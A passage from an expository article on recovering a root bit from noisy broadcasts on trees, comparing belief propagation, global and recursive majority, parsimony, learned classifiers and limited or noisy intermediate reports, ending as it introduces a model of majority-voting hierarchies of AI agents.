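Resistance rises with depth because deeper edges carry weaker signals, while extra branches provide parallel routes and reduce R.

The circuit also determines how much each leaf should count. When one unit of current flows from the root to the leaves, each leaf's weight is the current that reaches it divided by θ raised to the leaf's depth. The weighted sum of the leaves' bits then equals the root's bit on average. For any way of dividing the unit among the branches, the variance of this sum equals the energy that the circuit would lose as heat. Electric current divides so as to minimise that loss, so its weights give the smallest variance of any such division.

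The weights matter most when some branches have many more leaves than others. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the root has three children, one with five leaves below it and two with one leaf each. Top edges have resistance 0.36/0.64 = 0.563, and bottom edges have resistance 0.36/0.41 = 0.879. The five-leaf branch has total resistance 0.563 + 0.879/5 = 0.738, and each single-leaf branch has 1.441. The five-leaf branch therefore carries 49.4% of the current, and each of the others carries 25.3%.

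A plain count of the seven leaves is right 90.1% of the time. It almost always follows the large family of five siblings, and a single flip on that family's top edge can make the whole group wrong. The weighted vote gives each sibling 9.9% of the total weight, so the two single leaves together can just outvote all five. The weighted vote is right 93.6% of the time, and on this tree it always agrees with belief propagation, so no rule does better. The circuit bound guarantees only 86.6%.

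### At the threshold and just above it

When the branching number times θ² is exactly 1, recovery is possible if and only if the total resistance stays finite as the tree deepens, by the criterion of Pemantle and Peres. In a regular tree at the threshold, every level adds the same resistance, so the total grows without limit and recovery fails. A tree with the same branching number but about k² times as many nodes at level k has a resistance at that level that shrinks like 1/k², so the total is finite and the root can be recovered.

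At practical depths, accuracy declines gradually across the threshold. Garnier-Brun and colleagues find that a binary tree of depth n behaves much like one exactly at the threshold if its flip probability ε is within about 1/(4√2 × n) of the critical value. At depth 10 this margin is 0.018, so the critical zone runs from about 0.13 to 0.16. The normal estimate of accuracy at this depth is 72% for ε = 0.13, 67% at the critical value of 0.146, and 63% for ε = 0.16, so knowing which side of the critical value a ten-level tree is on is of little use.

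In an infinitely deep tree just above the threshold, the mutual information between the root and the leaves grows in proportion to how far the flip probability is below its critical value. For binary trees, Gu and colleagues prove that the constant of proportionality is between 8.16 and 14.21 bits, and their numerical evidence supports 8.16. If it is 8.16, a flip probability 0.01 below critical would leave about 0.08 bits.

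How fast accuracy grows is less certain. Gu and colleagues' proven bounds allow the advantage to grow in proportion to either the distance or its square root, and they conjecture the square root. The normal estimate also gives the square root. For a deep binary tree, it predicts that global majority is right about 64% of the time at a distance of 0.01 and 57% at a quarter of that distance, so the advantage halves. If the conjecture is correct, a small reduction in noise just past the threshold raises accuracy by a relatively large amount.

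### Different noise on different edges

The circuit bound also holds when each edge of the tree has its own correlation. In the resistance formula, θ²ᵏ becomes the product of the squared correlations along the path from the root, and the θ in 1 − θ² becomes the edge's own correlation.

*Broadcasting with Random Matrices* (Efthymiou and Zampetakis, 2023) studies regular trees in which each edge draws its flip probability at random and the observer knows the result. The threshold is where b times the average of θ² equals 1. Averaging the flip probabilities first would give a different answer. In a binary tree where half the edges, chosen at random, have ε = 0.01 and the other half have ε = 0.39, the average flip probability is 0.2. A uniform tree with ε = 0.2 has bθ² = 0.72, so the message is lost. In the mixed tree, θ² is 0.960 on the good edges and 0.048 on the bad ones. Compared with the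 uniform tree, the good edges raise the average θ² more than the bad ones lower it, so b times the average is 1.009 and recovery is just possible.

### Errors that siblings share

So far, siblings have inherited their parent's mistakes but made their own copying errors independently. A shared error reaches several siblings together, as when a supervisor sends them all the same wrong brief. We can model it by adding one edge between each node and its group of children. This edge flips with probability δ, so its correlation is φ = 1 − 2δ. It then splits into b ordinary edges, each with correlation θ.

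In the divergence argument from the previous section, the shared edge multiplies D by a further factor of at most φ², so recovery is impossible if bθ²φ² is below 1. If bθ²φ² is above 1, the total resistance is finite and recovery is possible. The threshold therefore depends only on θφ, the overall correlation between a parent and one of its children, and not on how much of the noise is shared.

The accuracy does depend on that. All information from the root passes through the first shared edge, so no observer can be right with probability above 1 − δ, however many children each node has. The table compares two trees in which each node has ten children and a child differs from its parent 10% of the time.

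| | All errors independent (ε = 0.1, δ = 0) | All errors shared (ε = 0, δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| bθ²φ² | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Best accuracy after one generation | 99.9% | 90% |
| Best accuracy at great depth | at least 96.9% | between 80% and 90% |

With a hundred children per node, accuracy would be at least 99.7% at any depth in the tree with independent errors, but still at most 90% in the tree with shared errors.

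We can distinguish these two trees by comparing siblings, but not by comparing parents with children. The correlation between siblings is θ², because the shared edge affects them equally. In these trees it is 0.64 when errors are independent and 1 when they are shared. In general, dividing the parent–child correlation by the square root of the sibling correlation gives φ, from which δ follows.

Gu (2026), in *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet*, analysed a related model in which each node has a random number of groups of children. In its simplest form, a whole group copies its parent correctly with probability λ, and otherwise every member gets an independent fair bit. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is still the point where the average number of children times λ² equals 1. Gu proves that this threshold is exact for groups of two or three, for groups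 of four in this simplest form, and for groups of five if λ is at least 1/46. Earlier work had shown that it is exact for groups of any size if λ is at least 0.2.

For groups of six or more with very small λ, recovery is sometimes possible below the threshold. This is probably because a large group rarely agrees by chance, so unanimity is a sign that the copying worked. Unanimity does not show this when a brief is wrong, because everyone who receives the brief agrees.

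### Trees that grow at random

Some trees have no fixed levels and grow one node at a time. *Broadcasting on random recursive trees* (Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. In its main model, each new node picks its parent uniformly at random from the existing nodes and copies the parent's bit, flipping it with probability ε. The observer sees the shape of the finished tree and every node's bit, but not the order in which the nodes were added, and has to guess the first node's bit. In a harder version, the observer still sees the tree's shape but only the leaves' bits.

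No rule can have an error rate below ε/2. The first two nodes are indistinguishable once their labels are removed, and with probability ε they have different bits, in which case any guess is wrong with probability 1/2.

A simple rule, guessing the bit of the tree's centroid, comes within a factor of two of this limit. The centroid is the node whose removal makes the largest remaining piece as small as possible, so it tends to be near the origin of the tree. In a large tree, this guess is wrong with probability at most ε. If only leaves are visible, the observer can use the leaf nearest the centroid, which gives a wrong answer with probability at most 13ε. This leaf's bit is a better guess than a coin toss for every ε below 1/2, so there is no counterpart to the Kesten–Stigum threshold in that range. Some leaves stay close to the root as these trees grow, unlike in a regular tree, where every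 leaf moves further away.

Majority voting does have a threshold. Let X be the number of nodes that match the root minus the number that do not. When the tree has n nodes, the next node attaches to a uniformly chosen parent and changes X by (1 − 2ε)X/n on average. The average of X therefore grows like n^(1 − 2ε), while chance variation from the individual flips is at least of order √n. The average grows as fast as the variation only if 1 − 2ε is greater than 1/2. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove that majority voting beats a coin toss in large trees if ε is below 1/4, and does not if ε is between 1/4 and 1/2.

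They also extended most of their results to preferential attachment, in which nodes with many children attract more. *A Random Walk Approach to Broadcasting on Random Recursive Trees* (Althaus, Hartung and Steiner, 2024) analysed majority voting with a method that did not depend on the details of how the tree grows. However, its error bound was proportional to √ε, which is much weaker for small ε.

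*Broadcasting on Random Trees* (Kardas, Shneer and Wachtel, 2026) gives a bound proportional to ε for a broad family of growth rules. Each new node attaches to an existing node with probability proportional to 1 + αk if that node is the root and 1 + αk + β otherwise, where k is the existing node's current number of children. Setting both parameters to zero gives uniform attachment, and a positive α favours nodes that already have many children. If α = β, attachment depends only on how many neighbours a node has, so the root has no special status.

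Their proof rescales the imbalance between the two bits to make it a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. When the root is +1, this martingale has mean 1. It converges to a random limit if the noise is low enough (ε below 1/8 is always sufficient). Majority can fail only if the limit is zero or negative, which has probability at most the limit's variance. The calculation is close to the one for regular trees, since both compare the variance of a count with its squared mean.

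For uniform attachment, the resulting bound on majority's error rate is about 4ε when ε is small and at most 8ε in general. With ε = 0.01, majority is wrong at most 4.1% of the time in a large tree. The centroid rule is wrong at most 1% of the time, and no rule can have an error rate below 0.5%. Unlike majority, which uses only the bits, the centroid rule also requires the shape of the tree.

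## Choosing a rule for reading the leaves

Even when a tree preserves its message, the observer needs a rule for guessing the message from the leaves. The main rules differ in accuracy, in what the observer must know, and in how much noise they tolerate. The comparisons here assume that the observer sees every leaf correctly and can store exact numbers at every node, because rules with limited memory or faulty nodes fail at lower noise levels.

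### Belief propagation

Belief propagation works up from the leaves. For each node it calculates m, the probability of +1 minus that of −1, given the leaves below it. At a leaf, m is the bit itself. For a node whose children have values m₁ to m_b, Jain and colleagues give the update:

m = (A − B)/(A + B)

A = (1 + θm₁) × … × (1 + θm_b)

B = (1 − θm₁) × … × (1 − θm_b)

A and B are proportional to the probabilities of the leaves below the node given that its bit was +1 or −1, respectively. The observer uses the sign of m at the root as the guess for the root's bit.

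No rule is more accurate, because this m is exact and its sign is the best guess for every pattern of leaves. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of nodes, whereas summing over every possible history of the tree takes exponential time.

If the three families of leaves in the nine-leaf tree with b = 3 and ε = 0.1 are + + +, + − − and + − −, the unanimous family gives its parent m = 0.997, and each split family gives m = −0.8. At the root, A = 1.798 × 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.233 and B = 0.202 × 1.64 × 1.64 = 0.544. The root therefore has m = −0.40, which means it was −1 with probability 70%.

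Taking logarithms turns the same calculation into a weighted vote. Each child adds log[(1 + θm)/(1 − θm)] to the log-odds of +1. The unanimous family contributes 2.19 towards +1, and the two split families contribute 1.52 each, or 3.03 together, towards −1. With θ = 0.8, no branch can contribute more than log 9, about 2.20, no matter how many leaves it has or how well they agree, because the edge above it may have flipped the sign.

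The observer has to know the tree and the flip probability ε. A wrong value of ε affects the stated confidence more than the guess. On this tree, any assumed ε below 0.257 gives the same guess as ε = 0.1 for every pattern of leaves. But an observer who assumed ε = 0.01 would be 96% confident of −1 in the example, when the correct figure is 70%. For larger trees, *Robust estimation of latent tree graphical models* (Mossel, Roch and Sly, 2011) gives an estimator of hidden bits that works even when the noise estimates are inexact.

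### Global majority

In the example, five of the nine leaves are + and four are −, so the global majority is +1, even though −1 is more likely. Evans and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that the global majority can differ from the most likely answer even on a regular tree.

If the root was −1, three flips are enough to produce the leaves: one on the edge to the unanimous family, and one on the edge to the odd + in each split family. If the root was +1, each split family needs two flips, which makes four. At ε = 0.1, each extra flip divides a history's probability by nine. There are four histories with four flips and one with three, so the odds are about 9 to 4 in favour of −1, or 69%, close to the exact 70%.

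As ε rises, each extra flip lowers an explanation's probability by a smaller factor, and above ε = 0.257 the count gives the likelier answer for this pattern. On a deep tree with three children per node, however, recovery becomes impossible once ε reaches 0.211.

The two rules disagree only on patterns of this type, which occur in about 1.6% of broadcasts at ε = 0.1. Their accuracy on this tree is therefore similar, at 95.3% for global majority and 95.9% for belief propagation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran both rules on the same simulated broadcasts on binary trees. The gap in accuracy was small at every noise level, but it was widest at intermediate noise and grew with depth.

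On a regular tree, an observer using global majority needs only the total of the leaves, without knowing ε or how the siblings are arranged, and the rule still works all the way down to the threshold bθ² = 1. Evans and colleagues also prove that someone who has only the total cannot improve on a majority vote. Any positive total is at least as likely when the root is +1 as when it is −1, so treating certain totals, such as multiples of four, differently would not help. This holds even if ε varies from level to level. On an irregular tree, though, the observer needs to know the tree and the noise to weight the leaves well.

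### Recursive majority

In recursive majority, the observer takes a vote among siblings, assigns the result to their parent, and repeats this up to the root. The observer has to know which nodes are siblings but not how noisy the edges are.

To see how the rule behaves, let a be the correlation between the bit that the vote assigns to a node and the node's true bit. The bit assigned to a child then has correlation θa with the true bit of the child's parent. With three children, the parent's vote combines three independent votes, each right with probability (1 + θa)/2. The advantage of that majority is the parent's new value of a:

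new a = (3θa − θ³a³)/2

The calculation starts with a = 1 at the leaves. When a is small, the cubic term hardly matters and each level multiplies a by about 3θ/2. The factor of 3/2 arises because a voter changes the outcome only when the other two are tied, which happens about half the time if their votes are nearly coin tosses. Each of the three voters is therefore decisive about half the time, which gives 3 × 1/2.

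If 3θ/2 is greater than 1, a weak signal grows on its way up and *a* settles at a positive value. If it is 1 or less, the signal dies out, because the cubic term only reduces *a*. Recursive majority therefore works on a three-child tree when θ is above 2/3. This corresponds to a flip probability below 1/6, or about 0.167, which is lower than the recovery threshold of 0.211.

With five children, the one-level map is:

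new a = (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8, where x = θa

Four voters tie with probability 3/8, so the slope is 15/8. The rule needs θ above 8/15, or ε below about 0.233, against a recovery threshold of 0.276. Mossel gives the limit for any odd number of children:

limit on ε = 1/2 − 2ᵇ/(4b × C)

where C is the number of ways to choose (b − 1)/2 items from b − 1.

Recursive majority requires bθ² to be more than 1.33 with three children and more than 1.42 with five. This threshold rises towards π/2, about 1.57, as b grows. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (Moitra, Perry and Wein, 2015) reports the corresponding factor of √(2/π) by which recursive majority falls short of the Kesten–Stigum threshold. With many children, the rule needs about 57% more of them than global majority does.

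At lower noise the comparison can go the other way. For three children, setting new a equal to a gives the limiting advantage:

a = √((3θ − 2)/θ³)

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.884, so recursive majority is right 94.2% of the time however deep the tree is. The second-moment calculation guaranteed only 85.9% for an observer who counts the leaves. That figure is a lower bound, so we need exact calculations to tell which rule is better, and those for the first few levels are enough.

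| Depth (b = 3, ε = 0.1) | Global majority | Recursive majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Any greater depth | at most 94.0% | at least 94.2% |

The limit on global majority in the last row follows from the data processing inequality. The count on each level depends on the root only through the count on the level above, and majority is the most accurate way to guess the root from a count, so the accuracy of global majority cannot rise with depth. Recursive majority is therefore the better rule at every depth from two onwards. It also gives a much tighter estimate of the best achievable accuracy on this tree, which lies between 94.2% and 95.9% at any depth beyond two.

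Near the threshold, global majority becomes more accurate than recursive majority. At ε = 0.19, recursive majority is right 65% of the time at depth 10, and its accuracy tends to 50% as the tree deepens. The normal estimate for global majority is about 72% at depth 10 and 69% in the limit. Each vote in recursive majority discards the difference between a unanimous family of siblings and a split one, and that difference matters most when every family gives only weak evidence.

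An observer can reduce this loss by voting over several generations at once. With three children per node, a vote among nine grandchildren has slope 9 × 70/256 = 2.46, since eight voters tie with probability 70/256. The signal crosses two edges, so the rule works if 2.46 × θ² > 1, which allows flip probabilities up to about 0.181. Mossel reports that repeated majority voting is the best method among rules that look a fixed number of generations down and keep one bit per node, but that the highest flip probability it tolerates is always below the threshold for recovery.

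When a node has an even number of children, their votes can tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote among four children is exactly as accurate as a vote among three, and a vote among two is exactly as accurate as reading one of them. On a binary tree, recursive majority with coin tosses is therefore no better than reading a single leaf.

### When whole branches are unreliable

Biologists often use recursive majority despite its lower noise limit, partly because noise levels can be hard to estimate and may differ from edge to edge. *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice* uses the rule to work out the shape of unknown trees, and explains that it works without noise estimates because majority voting reduces noise. The paper applies the vote several levels at a time so that the error stays below a fixed level all the way up the tree.

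Moitra and colleagues give another reason to prefer recursive majority to global majority. They suppose that whenever an edge flips, an adversary takes control of everything below it. Recursive majority can still recover the root's bit, but global majority fails on a deep tree because the adversary can set every leaf below a flipped edge to the wrong bit. Only the leaves with no flips on their path from the root are then sure to be correct. At ε = 0.1, these are 48% of the leaves at depth 7 and 12% at depth 20.

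In recursive majority, a captured branch still has only one vote at the node where it joins the rest of the tree. If p is the probability that the rule is right about a node, each child supplies a correct vote with probability at least (1 − ε)p, even if all the captured children vote wrongly. Applying this bound at every level of a tree with three children per node shows that the rule tolerates capture up to ε = 1/9. Above that, an adversary can make it fail almost always. At ε = 0.1, the rule is right at least 92.6% of the time at any depth, compared with 94.2% under ordinary noise.

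Even a much weaker adversary moves the threshold. Moitra and colleagues study trees with random numbers of children, where the adversary can only cut edges between nodes with different bits. These cuts remove only misleading branches, but for every average number of children above one, they find a noise level at which recovery is possible in the original tree and impossible for any rule after suitable cuts. An observer whose tree departs from the model should therefore not count on a rule working right up to bθ² = 1.

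### Parsimony

Parsimony means choosing the root bit of the history with the fewest flips. In the nine-leaf example it gives −1, because a root of −1 needs only three flips and a root of +1 needs four. When ε is small, each extra flip makes a history much less likely, so the most likely root bit always belongs to a history with the fewest flips.

The Fitch method finds the answer without listing the histories. *Analyzing the Accuracy of the Fitch Method for Reconstructing Ancestral States* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2009) describes it for binary trees. Each node receives a set of possible bits, and a leaf's set contains only its own bit. If the sets of two siblings overlap, their parent receives the overlap. Otherwise it receives both bits. A coin toss decides only if the root ends up with both. When each parent has an odd number of children, the corresponding procedure is the same as recursive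 majority, so the two rules have the same noise limits.

Keeping a tie open is what makes the binary case work. Let C be the probability that a node is undecided, and let D be the probability that its set contains only the true bit minus the probability that it contains only the wrong one. At the root, D is the observer's advantage. Zhang and colleagues derive the recursion:

new D = θ(1 + C)D

new C = (1 − 2C + 3C² − θ²D²)/2

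A child's answer passes to its parent in full if its sibling is undecided, which happens with probability C. If the sibling has a definite answer, the child can only confirm that answer or turn it into a tie, so the child has half as much influence. Each child therefore has an average weight of C + (1 − C)/2, and the two together have weight 1 + C.

As the signal fades, C approaches 1/3, and a node is equally likely to be right, wrong or undecided. Each level then multiplies D by 4θ/3, compared with θ when a coin toss settles every tie. The signal survives only if θ is above 3/4, so parsimony fails once ε reaches 1/8. When ε is between 0.125 and 0.146, the leaves of a deep binary tree still carry information about the root, but parsimony cannot recover it.

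Below 1/8, the limiting advantage is:

D = √((1 − 8ε)(1 − 4ε))/(1 − 2ε)²

Steel derived this formula by assuming that the accuracy converges as the tree gets deeper, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it does. At ε = 0.1, parsimony is right 77.1% of the time in the limit, while a normal approximation gives about 81% for global majority. At ε = 0.01, parsimony is wrong 1.07% of the time, and no rule on a binary tree of any depth can be wrong less than 1% of the time. So at low noise, knowing ε allows almost no improvement over parsimony.

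*Sufficient condition for root reconstruction by parsimony on binary trees* (Roch and Wang, 2021) extends the result to uneven noise. Parsimony works at every depth if all the flip probabilities stay below some fixed number less than 1/8. If each edge's flip probability is drawn independently from the same distribution, restricted to values below 1/2, an average below 1/8 is enough. For belief propagation, the average of θ² matters instead. Parsimony therefore gains less from some edges having very little noise, because the observer cannot give those edges extra weight.

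The same weakness can make extra leaves harmful. *More Taxa Are Not Necessarily Better* (2008) shows that parsimony applied to all the leaves can be less accurate than reading one leaf near the root. Suppose ε = 0.13 and one of the root's two children is a leaf, while the other is the top of a very deep binary tree. The leaf alone is right 87% of the time. Under parsimony, the deep tree gives a definite answer two thirds of the time, but about half of those answers are wrong, so they carry almost no information. Parsimony still gives them the same weight as the leaf's answer, and accuracy falls to 75%. Belief propagation would give the deep tree little weight.

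This cannot happen in a binary tree where every leaf is equally far from the root and all edges are equally noisy. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying parsimony to all the leaves of such a tree is at least as accurate as applying it to any three of them.

### Learning a rule from examples

Suppose the observer knows neither the tree nor the noise, but has records of past broadcasts that include the leaves and the root's true bit. In November 2026, Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied what a simple learner, a linear classifier, can do with such records. The classifier gives every leaf a weight and takes the sign of the weighted sum as its guess. They chose the weights by logistic regression, a standard method that penalises wrong and unconfident guesses, with an added penalty for large weights. The data came from binary trees with 6 to 16 levels, so the largest had 65,536 leaves. They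 tested each trained classifier on 200,000 new broadcasts.

With unlimited examples, the linear classifier learns global majority, which gives every leaf equal weight. The weights are equal because swapping the two branches below any node does not change the probabilities in a broadcast, and a series of such swaps can move any leaf to any other position. A linear classifier cannot learn belief propagation, which depends on how the leaves agree within families, but on binary trees global majority is almost as accurate.

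How many examples the classifier needs depends strongly on the noise. Let N be the number of leaves. For flip probabilities between about 0.080 and the threshold of 0.146, accuracy rises from 50% towards that of global majority when the number of examples is of order:

N^ω, where ω = 1 − 2 log₂(2θ²)

The exponent ω is 0.29 at ε = 0.1 and 0.58 at ε = 0.12, and it approaches 1 at the threshold. With ε = 0.12 and 65,536 leaves, the full formula puts the rise at about 1,300 examples. At that point, the limiting formula for deep trees predicts an accuracy of about 70%, compared with 73% for global majority.

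When ε is below 0.080, a single example is enough to beat a coin toss at any depth. The observer can use the leaves of one past broadcast as weights, reversing all their signs if that broadcast's root was −1. Each new leaf then counts in favour of +1 if it matches the corresponding weight. Multiplying the two trees node by node gives another broadcast tree with edge correlation θ², because an edge of the combined tree flips only when exactly one of the original edges does. The Kesten–Stigum condition for the combined tree is 2θ⁴ > 1, which holds when ε is below 0.080. Matching the accuracy of global majority takes more than one example.

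Adding training examples can also raise the classifier's error before lowering it again. The rise occurs when the penalty is weak and the number of examples is comparable to the number of leaves, because the classifier begins to fit accidental patterns in its training data. A stronger penalty smooths out this peak in error, and on the shallower trees the error only decreased as examples were added. The theory behind these results treats part of the variation among the leaves as Gaussian. Garnier-Brun and colleagues do not prove that this is justified, but the error rates in their simulations closely match the predictions.

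Another approach is to learn the tree first and then apply a rule that uses it. Closely related leaves agree more often than distant ones, so repeated broadcasts show which leaves are close relatives. The correlation between distant relatives is too weak to measure directly with few broadcasts, but an observer who has worked out the lower levels of the tree can estimate the ancestors' bits and compare those instead. Estimating these bits requires the same kind of inference as guessing the root, so the Kesten–Stigum threshold appears here too.

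Mossel and colleagues prove that, when bθ² is above 1, the number of broadcasts needed to learn the model grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of leaves, which in a regular tree is proportional to the square of the depth. The observer does not need to see the root's true bit in any of these broadcasts. The linear classifier needs a power of N because it does not use the fact that its data came from a tree.

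The table gives the flip probability at which each rule stops beating a coin toss on a very deep regular tree.

| Rule | What the observer needs | Limit, 2 children | Limit, 3 children | Limit, 5 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | The tree and ε | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.276 |
| Global majority | Only the total | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.276 |
| Recursive majority | The tree | fails with any noise | 0.167 | 0.233 |
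| Parsimony | The tree | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| Linear classifier | Enough labelled examples | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.276 |

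## Reading the leaves through layers that forget or make errors

Belief propagation and global majority work up to the Kesten–Stigum threshold because every node can pass an exact number to its parent. In an organisation, the intermediate layers summarise what they receive, and some of their reports arrive with errors. Both problems lower the noise level at which recovery fails. Errors in reading the leaves matter much less.

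### Reports with a limited vocabulary

Suppose each node can send its parent only one of L symbols, which takes log₂ L bits. Recursive majority uses two symbols. With four, a node could also report whether its evidence is strong or weak. Each node can compute its symbol from its children's symbols by any rule, even a partly random one, and the rule can change from level to level.

Evans and colleagues conjectured in 2000 that every rule of this kind stops working at a noise level strictly below the critical one. Recursive majority and parsimony fit this pattern. Global majority is not a counterexample, because the totals it passes up grow with the tree, so at depth n a node needs a number of bits proportional to n. Belief propagation needs real numbers, and Evans and colleagues asked how rounding them would affect the threshold.

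Jain and colleagues proved the conjecture for regular trees, assuming that all nodes on a level use the same rule. Let ε_c be the critical flip probability, and let ε(L) be the highest flip probability at which some rule with L symbols still works. For every branching factor there are positive constants c and C such that:

L^(−C) ≤ ε_c − ε(L) ≤ L^(−c)

The left-hand inequality means that no finite vocabulary reaches the threshold, and the right-hand one means that the gap shrinks at least as fast as a power of L. Jain and colleagues prove the right-hand inequality with a rounded version of belief propagation. Rounding to any fixed precision leaves a gap, but a node can work within a distance g of the critical flip probability using on the order of log(1/g) bits. For a binary tree, their proof shows only that the gap is at least some multiple of L^(−13), which may be far smaller than the true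 gap.

### Why a finite vocabulary falls short

The proof follows m, the probability of +1 minus that of −1, given the report a node sends. Near the critical noise level, little evidence survives and m is usually small. For small values, the belief propagation update is almost a plain sum:

m ≈ θ(m₁ + … + m_b)

Over several levels, m becomes a sum of many small independent contributions, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian. Jain and colleagues show this happens under any rule that preserves nearly all the available information. But if a report has L possible symbols, m can take only L values, and its distribution differs from every Gaussian by a margin of order 1/L. A rule with L symbols must therefore keep losing some information on the way up. Close enough to the threshold, bθ² exceeds 1 by too little to make up for this loss.

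Information need not be lost at every level, which makes the proof harder. Suppose nodes usually send 0 and only rarely send 1. If a parent sends 1 whenever any of its children does, it loses almost no information, because two children rarely send 1 at the same time. But this rule makes 1s about b times as common at each level, so it cannot preserve information for long. A scheme might instead alternate between steps that preserve information and steps that make 1s rare again. To rule out such schemes, Jain and colleagues have to track the loss over many levels at once.

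When nodes have many children, we can estimate how much a few extra bits help. The combined evidence at each node is then close to Gaussian, and rounding a Gaussian quantity to L values keeps a known share of its variance. A weak signal survives if bθ² times this share exceeds 1. The table uses the best rounding for each number of bits.

| Bits per report | Share of the variance kept | bθ² must exceed |
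|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 97% | 1.04 |
| 4 | 99% | 1.01 |

The first row reproduces the π/2 limit for recursive majority with many children. Adding a second bit for the strength of the evidence removes about three quarters of the loss from reporting only a verdict. In a tree with three children per node and ten levels, 16 bits are enough to pass up an exact count of the leaves. So at realistic depths, memory seriously limits a hierarchy only if its layers report verdicts without the evidence behind them.

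The limit also depends on each report going up the tree only once. Jain and colleagues cite a construction by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon that uses logic gates that each output a single bit to reproduce belief propagation's answer, except in very close cases. The construction uses every leaf's bit many times, and the number of uses grows exponentially with depth.

*Ising Model on Locally Tree-like Graphs* (Yu and Polyanskiy, 2022) gives the variance of belief propagation's evidence just above the threshold. Together with the Gaussian shape, this formula implies that the advantage for a deep binary tree is about 2.7 times the square root of the distance between ε and its critical value. Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy had conjectured this square-root growth. At a distance of 0.01, the best accuracy is about 63%.

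### Noisy reports

Now suppose that nodes can send as much as they like, but each report passes through a noisy link before the parent reads it. Jain and colleagues measure the damage with a contraction factor η. If D is the symmetrised divergence between the distributions of a report when the root is +1 and when it is −1, the noise reduces D to at most η times its previous value. They prove that recovery is impossible, whatever rule the nodes use, if:

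bθ²η < 1

The proof is the earlier impossibility argument with an extra factor of η at every level.

If the link replaces a report with a meaningless one 10% of the time, η is at most 0.9. With three children per node, this lowers the highest tolerable flip probability from 0.211 to at most 0.196. Jain and colleagues also consider links that add Gaussian noise to m and then clip the result to the range from −1 to 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, η is at most 0.954 and the highest tolerable flip probability is at most 0.205. Neither a better rule nor a larger memory can remove the loss caused by a given link.

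The simplest noisy link carries one bit and sometimes flips it. Its upward fidelity γ is 1 minus twice its flip probability, and η is γ², for the same reason that a flip on the way down contributes a factor of θ². Recovery through such links is therefore impossible if bθ²γ² is less than 1. It may still be impossible if the value is above 1, because a single bit also leaves out how strong the evidence is.

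Computer scientists had encountered the same problem in von Neumann's question about unreliable gates. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate, so its wiring forms a tree. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact noise level below which formulas built from gates with an odd number of inputs can reliably compute every Boolean function. This level equals the limit for recursive majority. It is 1/6 for three inputs, which Hajek and Weller had found earlier, and about 0.233 for five.

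In a formula, the inputs can be perfect and the gates make mistakes, while in recursive majority on a broadcast tree, the message picks up errors on the way down and the votes are exact. Evans and colleagues point out that the recursions are nevertheless identical, because a flip with probability ε multiplies a correlation by 1 − 2ε wherever it occurs. A deep hierarchy that uses majority votes therefore has the same error threshold whether errors occur only in delegation or only in reporting.

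*Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) shows that formulas built from two-input gates cannot reliably compute every function once the gates' noise reaches about 8.9%, even if the inputs are perfect. Noise also limits the simpler task of remembering one bit. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) finds that layers of randomly connected majority gates can preserve a bit indefinitely only if the gates' noise is below a critical level.

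Circuits that are not trees can send a bit along several paths. In *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, Evans and Schulman derived a tight bound on how much information a signal loses in a noisy channel, and used it to show how deep noisy circuits must be. In the form that Evans and colleagues quote, the information about an input bit that reaches a set of gates is at most the sum of θ²ᵏ over all paths from the input to those gates, where k is the number of noisy steps in each path. Extra paths can therefore help, but long ones add little.

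### Noisy leaves

Errors at the leaves occur only once, while errors in the layers occur at every level. Janson and Mossel (2004), in *Robust reconstruction on trees is determined by the second eigenvalue*, call recovery robust if it remains possible under any amount of leaf noise short of complete randomness. Their noise can erase leaves, replace them with random values or pass them through extra steps of the broadcast. They show that the threshold for robust recovery is bλ² = 1, where λ is the channel's second eigenvalue.

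In the symmetric two-message case, λ equals θ, so this is the ordinary threshold. With more than two messages or asymmetric noise, the root can sometimes be recovered even when bλ² is below 1, but not once the leaves are noisy enough.

Heavy leaf noise makes the mathematics easier because the evidence starts out weak, and we only need to determine whether it grows as it moves toward the root. *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems* (2018) describes robust recovery as amplifying an infinitesimal amount of distant information into a lasting amount at the root. Gu uses the same idea to prove exact thresholds, first showing that the evidence falls below a certain strength and then that evidence this weak dies out.

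Above the threshold, leaf noise does not change the limit that accuracy approaches as the tree gets deeper. The table shows this for recursive majority with three children per node and ε = 0.1. In its last column, the observer misreads each leaf with probability 25%, so the calculation starts with a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1.

| Depth | Accuracy with every leaf read correctly | Accuracy with 25% of leaves misread |
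|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Limit | 94.2% | 94.2% |

When leaves are misread, accuracy rises with depth, because a deeper tree has more leaves over which the misreadings can cancel. Yu and Polyanskiy prove that, as depth grows, belief propagation approaches the same limit however good or bad the leaf readings are, as long as they carry some information. Earlier proofs covered only part of the range of noise levels. In a shallow tree, however, misreading the leaves can lower accuracy substantially, by 14 percentage points at depth 2.

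Yu and Polyanskiy also give the observer a noisy observation of every intermediate node. In a very deep tree, the leaves then add nothing to what these observations reveal about the root, even if each observation is only slightly better than chance. The message reaches nodes near the root after fewer copying steps, so even weak observations of those nodes remain useful when the leaves no longer are.

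### When votes grow stronger or die out

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, apply this kind of analysis to hierarchies of AI agents. In their model, no instruction travels down the tree. Each leaf agent makes its own judgment on a yes-or-no question, and the layers above combine these judgments by majority vote. The model has four ingredients:

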